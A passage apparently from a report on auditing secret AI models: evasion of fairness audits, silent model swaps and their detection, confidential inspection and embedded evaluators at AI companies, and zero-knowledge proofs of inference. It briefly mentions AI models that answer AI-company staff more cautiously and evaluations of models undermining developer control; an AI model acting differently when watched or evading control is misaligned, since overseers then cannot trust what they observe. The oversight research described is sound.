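Private data help the auditor, but they don't always stop a company from hiding a gap. In experiments with US census records and photographs of celebrities, companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. When the researchers then increased the audit set from 100 cases to 5,000, companies could no longer hide any of the gap on an easy task, recognising whether someone in a photograph is smiling. On harder tasks, such as predicting from census records whether someone has a job, they could still hide part of it. Even good models make many mistakes on such tasks, so the auditor has to tolerate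 a high error rate, and false answers can pass as honest mistakes.

The lender would be a difficult case for this check. Loan repayment is hard to predict, and in the earlier example 600 of every 1,000 applicants of each sex would repay. Correct decisions would therefore approve men and women at the same rate, so the lender could move the model's answers towards equality without necessarily making them less accurate. According to the theory, the check has no chance of detecting manipulation when the auditor's own data show no gap between the sexes.

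### Whether customers get the tested model

The lender could also answer every question honestly and change its model the next day. In *Fairness Auditing*, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) calculate how much worse the new model could be if it had to agree with the old one only on the applications in the audit set.

Suppose the lender has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants and approves 620 of the men and 580 of the women. It would widen the gap most by changing 960 decisions, approving the 380 men it had refused and refusing the 580 women it had approved. An auditor who checks 400 applications can block at most 400 of these changes. The other 560 would widen the gap by 56 percentage points, from 4 to 60. Checking more applications reduces the possible widening, which reaches zero only at 960 checks. The calculation assumes a model flexible enough to treat every applicant separately. In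 experiments with ordinary models, the gap widened by less than the calculation allows, but larger audit sets did not eliminate the widening.

A model can also change without any intent to deceive, because companies often update their systems. Abraham and Bucknall use the term "silent update" for a change that affects users but that the company does not disclose. The change may be to the weights, a safety filter, the hidden instructions that accompany each request, or the rule that decides which model handles the request. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of nine AI companies let outsiders confirm that customers get the model described in the safety report.

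To connect a safety report to a service, an outsider needs to know exactly which version the company tested and needs evidence that the service runs it. Only Anthropic named a fixed version that customers could request, and some of the results it reported came from other internal versions. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 covers "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not match these names to the dated versions customers request, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Even a precise version name in the service's reply does not prove which version is running, because the company supplies the name.

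These findings show that evidence is missing, not that any company swapped its model. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, keeps better records. It labels each version with a hash, a short code computed from the version's contents, and keeps old versions available. A tester can record the hash and later check that it has not changed, but must still trust Replicate to report it truthfully. Abraham and Bucknall also propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith, because the terms of six of the nine companies could discourage them.

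Outsiders can sometimes tell from the answers alone that one model has been swapped for another. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes a tool that needs only eight questions to distinguish 42 versions of language models with over 95 per cent accuracy. It also cites research that found such software-only methods unreliable against subtle substitutions, such as a slightly altered copy of the same model.

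An auditor can do better with an authentic copy of the model for comparison. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, compare a service's answers with those of a genuine model that the auditor runs. The test questions look like ordinary traffic, which makes it harder for a company to recognise the test and respond with the genuine model.

*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses a harder case, in which a company sends only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. The auditor uses the genuine model to calculate how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. Honest companies run the same model with different settings, which can make all the answers somewhat more or less surprising. The method therefore adjusts for any shift shared by the whole batch, then counts the answers that still stand out.

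An *API-TAIL* audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in access fees. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent for each of 26 services that the researchers classed as honest. When another model wrote a tenth of the answers, the method detected this at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. An adapted version of Zhu and colleagues' test detected no substitution at this rate in the settings where the researchers compared the two methods. But in one setting, *API-TAIL* never detected that a tenth of the answers came from the previous release of the same model.

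*API-TAIL* requires the weights of the model that the company claims to run. The researchers tested it on Qwen and Gemma models, whose weights anyone can download. The lender's weights are secret, so an outsider has no copy of the claimed model to compare with the one that refuses applicants. Either an auditor must hold the weights in confidence, or the lender must fix its model in advance with a cryptographic commitment, which would expose a later swap.

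## Confidential inspection by courts, regulators and embedded evaluators

An auditor who needs an authentic copy of the lender's model can get one from the lender and promise to keep it secret. This is the weak version of the separation claim, which denies premise 3 (that disclosure forfeits protection). Much depends on who chooses the inspectors and what they may tell others.

### Article 78 of the EU AI Act

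Article 78 of the AI Act limits how authorities use their powers of access. It requires them, and anyone else who helps to apply the Act, to keep information confidential. Authorities may request only data that are "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. They must protect the data against attackers and delete them when no longer needed.

The Maltese lawyer Ian Gauci argues in *Secrecy Without Oversight* that these conditions favour secrecy. The Act does not define "strictly necessary", so a company can dispute each request, and it needs little evidence to call a file a trade secret. The Act also has no procedure for settling such disputes. An authority might have to go to court to see the file, and the company could meanwhile supply a redacted version or nothing.

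Gauci gives no example of a company that has blocked a request this way, and the duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027. Article 78 restricts what authorities may ask for and what they may do with the answers, but it does not give companies a right to refuse. Delay is the more plausible danger. The Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 reduces that danger for general-purpose models by specifying the access that evaluators may demand, but it does not cover credit models.

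Gauci would reverse the burden of proof. A company would have 30 days to show what specific harm disclosure would cause, and if it failed, the authority would get access in a secure environment. He points out that European competition law already has suitable methods, such as the confidentiality ring, in which a court lets a small named group see sensitive evidence.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

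In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice decided a similar dispute (case C-203/22) over an Austrian mobile phone contract that would have cost only €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had assessed the customer's credit, relied on trade secrecy to limit its explanation. The dispute passed through several Austrian authorities before a Vienna court referred it to the EU court.

The court held that the explanation must cover the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. A mathematical formula would not be enough, since she could not be expected to understand it. The company might satisfy the duty by telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result. The lender in the running example could, without revealing any weights, tell its refused applicant that it would have approved her with two more years in her job.

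The court ruled that when trade secrets are at issue, the data protection authority or a court sees the disputed information and weighs the two sides' interests in each case. It rejected both a general right to withhold trade secrets and a general duty to reveal them.

This arrangement also helps an applicant who cannot check the explanation she receives, because an authority that has seen the underlying method can tell whether the explanation matches it. But the authority may still decide that protecting the secret outweighs her interest in some of the details. The ruling also concerns one person's right to an explanation, so it does not require anyone to measure the lender's approval gap.

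### UnitedHealth's internal records

US courts obtain internal material mainly through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant evidence. The Minnesota ruling that Cofone cites as an example of graduated disclosure concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that the insurer used these estimates to cut off care that doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth has said the tool is only a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

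In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims but let the breach of contract claims continue, because the insurance documents described decisions as made by clinical staff and doctors. In March 2026 it ordered UnitedHealth to produce internal records about the system but did not require it to publish source code.

Records are more useful than code in this dispute. The code could show how nH Predict calculates 17 days of care, but not whether an employee felt free to approve 30. Instructions to staff and records of how often they departed from the estimate are better evidence of that freedom. A court can restrict sensitive records to the lawyers and experts in the case, so producing them need not expose the insurer's secrets.

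Discovery has the advantage that neither side chooses the judge, and a company that defies an order faces penalties. But it starts only after someone has sued, and here the order came more than two years after the complaint. Discovery is therefore of little use for checking a system before it harms anyone.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access like an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught problems like the 2026 attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problems arose much earlier in development. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and its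 response to warning signs, which an outsider with access only to the model cannot examine.

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company admit embedded evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" the same month. The two companies' arrangements differed considerably.

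### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving such access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic said it could not publish all its safety information because some would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would let evaluators see the information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

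Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions. In September, Amodei had listed the permitted grounds as security, legal privilege and proprietary information, and had ruled out redacting a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

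Anthropic itself chose METR and its other evaluators. The others, which include the consultancy Accenture and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

### OpenAI's terms for four assessors

In September, OpenAI set out principles under which companies would have time to fix problems before assessors published them and could request redactions (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with a separate subject. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and on OpenAI's descriptions, which are quoted at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

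| Assessor | Subject | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results, records of flagged behaviour |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Versions saved during the run, the model's attempts at tasks, monitoring records |
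| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for reward | A handful of models with their unedited reasoning, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and correcting models during training | The models' internal computations |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions. Transluce staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December. OpenAI must approve each of them beforehand and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee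 of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI receives it before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. The board committee will get the complete report. Leaving internal models out of the public version is a serious limitation, because their risks are one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators.

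Apollo has more time, with six people at OpenAI for four months, and plans two public reports. But it may publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Only independent evidence verifies the information, because OpenAI's confirmation is still the model owner's word. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the agreement.

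Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complains that only two of the assessors seem to be free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

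Restricted conversations matter because an auditor may not know which files to request. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, tells Krywko that an auditor given a million documents can achieve as little as an auditor given none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people.

Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, but he welcomes the programme because the assessors are credible and OpenAI admitted them voluntarily. Goodfire is the least like an outside check. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

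### The dispute over publication

In September, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish in private negotiations. Two days later, Anthropic announced terms that gave METR the final say on publication, except for redactions.

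Another person with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. The overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

METR's next report on Anthropic illustrates the problem. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because a company whose AI builds better AI could advance faster than anyone can supervise. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused most of the acceleration.

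METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Evidence of how a company accelerated its R&D is useful to both risk assessors and rivals, so even a company acting in good faith can redact the facts on which an assessor's conclusion depends.

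The lender's approval gap has no such overlap. An auditor could inspect the weights in confidence and publish the two approval rates, which reveal almost nothing about how the model works. Confidential inspection works best when the finding and the evidence the public needs can be separated from the secret. Otherwise, the conflict between protection and disclosure returns when the auditor publishes.

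### Dependence on the audited company

Critics doubt that an evaluator can be independent of a company that chooses it, houses it and can dismiss it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not. Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

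Working inside the company may strengthen such ties. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, told Krywko that embedding was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", meaning that evaluators come to share the outlook of the people they assess. Chiodo expects them to find it harder to criticise colleagues they drink with on Friday nights. But he also wants auditors to have more access to people, which is hard to reconcile with keeping their distance. Rotating the evaluators might limit friendships, but each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

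METR's record is the best reply. In May, well before the embedding began, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument about the catastrophic risk from AI that automates research. It found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion and expected the company to revise the public version.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also found a misleading impression in another Anthropic document. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the confidential version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the confidential figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that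 "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was not false, but only someone who could read both versions could have shown how much it left out.

These examples show that METR's ties to the industry have not kept it from criticising Anthropic in public. They do not resolve Gyges's point about revocation, because nobody knows what would happen if METR reached a conclusion that threatened the release of a valuable model. Expelling METR would damage Anthropic's reputation, but bank examiners do not have to rely on that deterrent to keep their access.

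Money is a separate source of dependence. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic does pay Accenture, and concedes that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but it also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. A pooled fund would let AI companies pay for evaluation without any of them choosing who gets the money.

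Evaluators may also depend on employees who fear for their jobs. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that recent firings at OpenAI show the danger of relying on self-policing. Employees who might be fired for speaking openly are unlikely to volunteer problems, especially in conversations that the company has to approve.

Models may also behave better for embedded evaluators than for ordinary customers. Transluce researchers found in August that models adapted to the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but answers to employees of AI companies tended to be more cautious. An evaluator who uses an employee's account may therefore want to repeat some tests as an ordinary customer.

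### Leaks and moves to rivals

AI companies have the opposite worry, that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. Reuters reported that the precautions under discussion included having employees watch embedded teams and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. OpenAI's published protocols provide for a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which in other industries delay a person's move to a competitor.

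Attackers can also steal information from an evaluator. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for accessing public AI models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. Working on a company's own equipment reduces this risk because the evaluator has less need to keep copies of the company's information elsewhere.

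Six more people add little to the risk a large company already takes with its own staff. But an organisation that inspects several competitors could combine what it learns from each, which an ordinary employee cannot do. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a ban on working with both at once could apply only to individual evaluators, not to METR as a whole.

Some precautions also make inspection less effective. Employees may say less when a colleague is watching, and barring experts from working for two companies leaves fewer for each. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, and such people are scarce. Secure rooms and cooling-off periods seem preferable, because they restrict what evaluators can take away more than what they can find out.

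### A report the public cannot check

The public has to take even an honest and independent evaluator's judgment on trust. Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the redactions in METR's report on the company. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that this made it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

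The refusal exposes a gap in the weak version of the separation claim. METR verified something for itself, but a committee of an elected parliament has to rely on METR's word, much as a regulator without access has to rely on the company's. METR's word is better evidence because it has less reason to mislead than Anthropic, but the committee still cannot tell whether another competent evaluator would have reached the same conclusion.

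Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists need to trust only that the evaluators are not lying, not that they made every difficult judgment correctly. Publication also helps outsiders distinguish rigorous evaluators from friendly ones, which makes it harder for a company to hire a friendly one. It also lets competitors learn from one another's safety practices, which they rarely share directly.

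Cotra's argument is strongest where no accepted method of measurement exists. Two auditors who count the lender's approvals on the same applications should get the same approval gap, and a third can repeat the count. Nobody has a comparable procedure for measuring the risk that humans lose control of an AI system. Companies' claims about this risk are often too vague to prove or disprove, and two careful evaluators could read the same records differently. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence about Anthropic had several plausible interpretations.

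Evaluators can at least disclose how much is missing. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures help readers tell harmless redactions from damaging ones. METR's Lucas Sato explained that the redactions in its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 covered details of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report, and that none affected the conclusions. Because METR could also describe the redactions in the Anthropic report, readers know that those were far more serious.

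A second confidential reader would add another check. OpenAI's board committee will be the second reader of Transluce's findings, although it belongs to the foundation that oversees OpenAI and is not a public body. A regulator with its own experts could read the unredacted evidence and report publicly whether it supports the conclusion, without revealing the secrets. The public could then compare the two judgments. It would still have to trust both readers, but a mistake or a favour by either would be easier to discover.

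### The unpublished White House framework

The US government withheld its rules for inspecting AI models from the public. A presidential order of June 2026 led to a voluntary framework for government reviews of certain powerful AI models before release. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration completed the framework on 1 August and showed it to selected technology companies. The administration largely left out smaller companies and developers of open-source models. In September, more than 25 organisations from the political left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework.

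Trade secrecy is a poor defence for withholding such rules. A framework written by a government is not a company's invention, and officials could remove any confidential details companies had supplied. The companies that had seen the framework could already tailor their models to the test, though officials might fear that publishing it would lead developers to do this. Officials could have limited that risk by publishing the standards and procedures and keeping only the test questions secret.

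Secret rules weaken accountability more than secret evidence does. If the lender's supervisor examines the lender's model weights in confidence, outsiders can still read the law and ask whether the supervisor applied it. But outsiders cannot tell how demanding the standard was for a model that passed if the criteria are also secret. The coalition also objected that secret criteria entrench the biggest companies, since everyone else has to prepare without knowing what reviewers will look for.

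### What US states require of outside auditors

Three states passed laws on outside audits in 2026, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Only one of the states requires companies to be audited. The coalition, an advocacy group, took part in drafting or debating some of the laws.

Illinois's SB 315 requires developers of the most advanced models to undergo an independent audit every year, and sets rules on the auditor's access, record retention and the publication of results. These developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and update it annually, so the auditor can compare the company's conduct with a public document. The annual audit requirement partly answers Gyges's objection, because a company that expels one auditor still has to find another.

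California has started by regulating AI auditors. SB 813 directs a state agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a public register and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Registration could give the state some control over who does this work, but neither law requires companies to hire a registered auditor. Virginia's HB 797 only calls on a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

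None of this guarantees an audit of the model that refused the applicant. The Illinois mandate covers developers of advanced models, not lenders with small credit models. The lender would be inspected only if its supervisor, a court or a settlement required it, or if it volunteered.

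## Proving a property of a hidden model with zero-knowledge proofs

Under confidential inspection, everyone except the inspector has to rely on the inspector's word. A zero-knowledge proof removes that dependence because anyone can check it without learning the secret information it is based on. The lender could prove to a regulator that its approval gap is small, and the refused applicant or a rival lender could check the same proof without seeing the model. If this works, premise 2 is false, because verification does not require disclosing technical internals, even to an auditor.

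### What the proof guarantees

Cryptographers often illustrate zero-knowledge proofs with a prover who wants to convince a colour-blind auditor that two balls, one red and one green, differ in colour. The auditor holds the balls behind her back, decides whether to swap them, shows them again and asks the prover whether she did. A prover who can see the difference always answers correctly. If the balls were the same colour, the prover could only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million. Repeated correct answers therefore convince the auditor that the balls differ without revealing which one is red.

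The exact definition involves a public statement *x* and private evidence *w*, which cryptographers call the witness. For the lender, *x* is a claim about its approval gap and *w* includes the model. A relation *R* contains every pair (*x*, *w*) in which the evidence makes the statement true. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, list three properties that audits of machine-learning models typically need:

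- *Completeness*: if (*x*, *w*) belongs to *R* and both sides follow the procedure, the auditor always accepts.
- *Knowledge soundness*: if the auditor accepts, the prover holds some *w* for which (*x*, *w*) belongs to *R*, except with negligible probability.
- *Zero knowledge*: the exchange reveals nothing except that such a *w* exists.

Ordinary soundness only rules out proofs of false statements, so it is weaker than knowledge soundness. Audits need knowledge soundness because a lender should not pass by proving that a fair model exists when it does not have that model.

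Cryptographers define zero knowledge using a simulator, a program that receives *x* but not *w* and produces imitation exchanges. If no feasible test can distinguish the imitations from real exchanges, the auditor learns nothing from the real ones that she could not have worked out alone. The colour-blind auditor could write a convincing record of the ball game by herself, since she knows when she swapped the balls.

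Someone trying to cheat always has some chance of success, but designers can make that chance tiny. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, calculates a chance of 2<sup>−103</sup>, or about 1 in 10<sup>31</sup>, for one recent system.

### Sealing the model

A proof about one model is of little use to the applicant if the lender can decide on her loan with another. The lender therefore starts by publishing a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. It combines the model *h* with a random number *ρ* and computes

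com = Commit(*h*; *ρ*)

In a simple version, com is a hash, or short code, of *h* and the random number *ρ*. The commitment is *hiding* if com reveals nothing about *h*. It is *binding* if nobody can feasibly find a different model that produces the same com with any random number. The random number helps with hiding because, without it, a rival who suspected that the lender used a particular model could hash that model and check whether the result matched com.

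Many proof systems also require the owner to reveal a small part of the committed data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the hash-based way to do this, a Merkle tree. The owner hashes the data in pieces, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains. To reveal one piece out of a billion, the owner supplies about 30 intermediate hashes that connect it to the final hash.

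### Checking a long calculation quickly

The auditor cannot repeat the lender's calculation, because she does not have the model. Proof systems turn the calculation into equations between whole numbers (strictly, remainders after division by a large prime) and test those equations at random points. One of the main methods, sumcheck, suits neural networks well because they rely on matrix products, whose entries are sums.

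Suppose the lender claims that *f*(*x*, *y*) = 2*x* + *y* + 3*xy* adds up to 9 over the four cases in which *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1.

1. The lender adds up the two cases for *y* and sends the formula *g*(*x*) = 7*x* + 1. The auditor checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 1 + 8 = 9.
2. The auditor picks a random number, say 5, and calculates *g*(5) = 36. The lender must now show that *f*(5, 0) + *f*(5, 1) = 36, and sends *h*(*y*) = 16*y* + 10. The auditor checks that 10 + 26 = 36.
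3. The auditor picks another random number, say 3, and calculates *h*(3) = 58. She compares this with *f*(5, 3), which is also 58.

A lender that claimed a total of 10 would have to send a false formula somewhere. Two different straight lines meet at most at one point, so a random choice among billions of numbers would almost certainly expose the lie. The saving grows with the size of the sum, because a sum of 2<sup>*n*</sup> terms takes only *n* rounds. The auditor can check a billion terms in about 30 rounds.

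At the end, the auditor needs the value of *f* at just one point. If *f* contains secret weights, the lender opens its commitment at that point, using random masks so that the values reveal nothing about the weights. For steps that are not simple sums, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, the lender proves that each input-output pair it used appears in a table of permitted pairs. The lender can also derive the "random" numbers by hashing its own earlier messages, because it cannot steer the hash's output. This turns the conversation into a file that anyone can check later.

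### The lender's audit from start to finish

Let *A*<sub>m</sub> and *A*<sub>w</sub> be the numbers of men and women the model approves, out of *n*<sub>m</sub> and *n*<sub>w</sub> applicants. The lender has to prove that

|*A*<sub>m</sub>/*n*<sub>m</sub> − *A*<sub>w</sub>/*n*<sub>w</sub>| ≤ *t*

for an agreed threshold *t*. The audit could run as follows:

1. The lender finishes training its model *h* and publishes com.
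2. The auditor collects applications from 10,000 men and 10,000 women that the lender had not seen when it published com, and sends them to the lender.
3. The lender runs the model on all 20,000. It proves that it knows an *h* and a *ρ* that produce com, and that under this *h* the two numbers of approvals differ by at most 260.
4. The auditor checks the proof and signs com as certified.
5. When a real applicant later applies, the lender sends its decision with a second proof, that the model inside com gives this decision on her application. Software on her phone or at a consumer group could check it.

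The limit in step 3 is 260 approvals, or 2.6 percentage points, which leaves room for sampling error below the claimed four points.

The auditor learns only that the model passed, whereas a black-box audit would show her 20,000 decisions. But the lender usually has to reveal the model's general design. In *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026), for example, both sides agree on the architecture beforehand, and only the weights stay secret.

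Step 5 also exposes silent updates, because proofs from a changed model would not match the certified commitment.

### Proofs about small models

Early systems could handle only simple models. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Policharla, 2024) describes proofs that a company trained a logistic regression, a basic statistical model, on a sealed dataset of 4 gigabytes. The proofs took about 4,000 times as much work as the training itself, or more than an hour for each second of training. Policharla argues that such proofs can imitate white-box access without revealing the model, but they can do so only for questions the auditor states in advance.

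ZKAudit, also from 2024, extended proofs of training to a recommendation model and to MobileNet v2, an image classifier with about 3.5 million parameters. According to Scaramuzza and colleagues, a company can use it to answer questions about copyright or censorship without revealing the model's weights or training data.

*ExpProof* (2025) addresses why the lender turned the applicant down. It adapts LIME, a popular method that makes many small changes to an input and fits a simple formula to the model's responses. The formula might show that her short time in her job counted heavily against her. The lender then proves that it calculated this explanation correctly from the sealed model. Each proof took under two minutes to produce and a fraction of a second to check. A lender that refused 1,000 people a day would need at most about 33 hours of computing time a day, which two machines could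 supply. The proof does not make LIME more accurate, and a simple formula can still describe a complicated model badly.

FairZK, which Tianyu Zhang and co-authors also published in 2025, needs no test dataset. It calculates an upper limit on a model's unfairness from the weights and summary information about the inputs, then proves that the calculation is correct. The proof for the largest network, which had 47 million parameters, took 343 seconds. A model's actual unfairness may be well below the limit, so a fair model could fail to get a useful certificate.

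In August 2026 Zhong and colleagues presented PANDA, which proves that a model is *locally robust* at a given input *x*<sub>0</sub>, meaning that every input within a distance *ε* of *x*<sub>0</sub> gets the same classification. Testing cannot establish this, because there are too many nearby inputs to try. PANDA uses an existing algorithm called CROWN, which computes upper and lower bounds on each layer's values. Finding good bounds takes a long search, but checking them is easy, so the model owner searches outside the proof and proves only that the bounds hold.

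Zhong and colleagues proved robustness for networks with more than 2.9 million parameters in 5 minutes, and checking the proof took 10 seconds. They note that earlier work on a related fairness property was limited to about 100 parameters. For the lender, a proof could show that a slightly different income would not have changed the decision on a particular application. It cannot show this for everyone, because a model that approves some people and refuses others must change its decision somewhere between them.

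Scaramuzza and colleagues focus more on fitting such tools into a company's routine. Their framework, ZKMLOps, classifies an auditor's question by whether it concerns the data, the training, individual decisions or later monitoring, and helps the company choose a suitable proof system. Their worked example is an audit of a financial risk model. They conclude that full zero-knowledge proofs suit audits on demand, while methods that need less computation may be enough where a company must check a constant stream of decisions.

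### Proofs about language models

Proofs about language models are much harder to produce because they have to account for every intermediate value as well as the weights. Xia and colleagues report that proving one small fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model takes a total of about 2.9 terabytes of memory. The work fits on one 80-gigabyte processor only because their system handles one layer at a time. Proofs also need exact whole numbers, while AI chips are built for low-precision arithmetic.

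The largest language model with practical zero-knowledge proofs in late 2026 appears to be Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights Meta has published. It has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token, or word fragment. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, the system that proves the model's answers. Researchers at Anthropic built it with colleagues from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare.

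The table compares FlashProve with zkLLM, a system from 2024, and with Solberg's Sable, also from November 2026.

| System | Model | Proving time on one processor | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Under 200 kilobytes | Yes |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, about 17 billion in use per token | About 220 seconds for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 18.8 megabytes per request | Yes |
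| Sable | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 megabytes | No |

Before FlashProve can prove anything, the company must commit to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes. One commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. A customer can check each proof in about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

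When requests are batched, proving each one takes about 9 seconds on an H100, a data-centre chip, and costs under one cent if the chip rents for $3 an hour. But proving took 72 to 94 times as much processor time as an efficient service needs to produce the answers, so a company that proved every reply would need dozens of extra chips for each one that serves customers.

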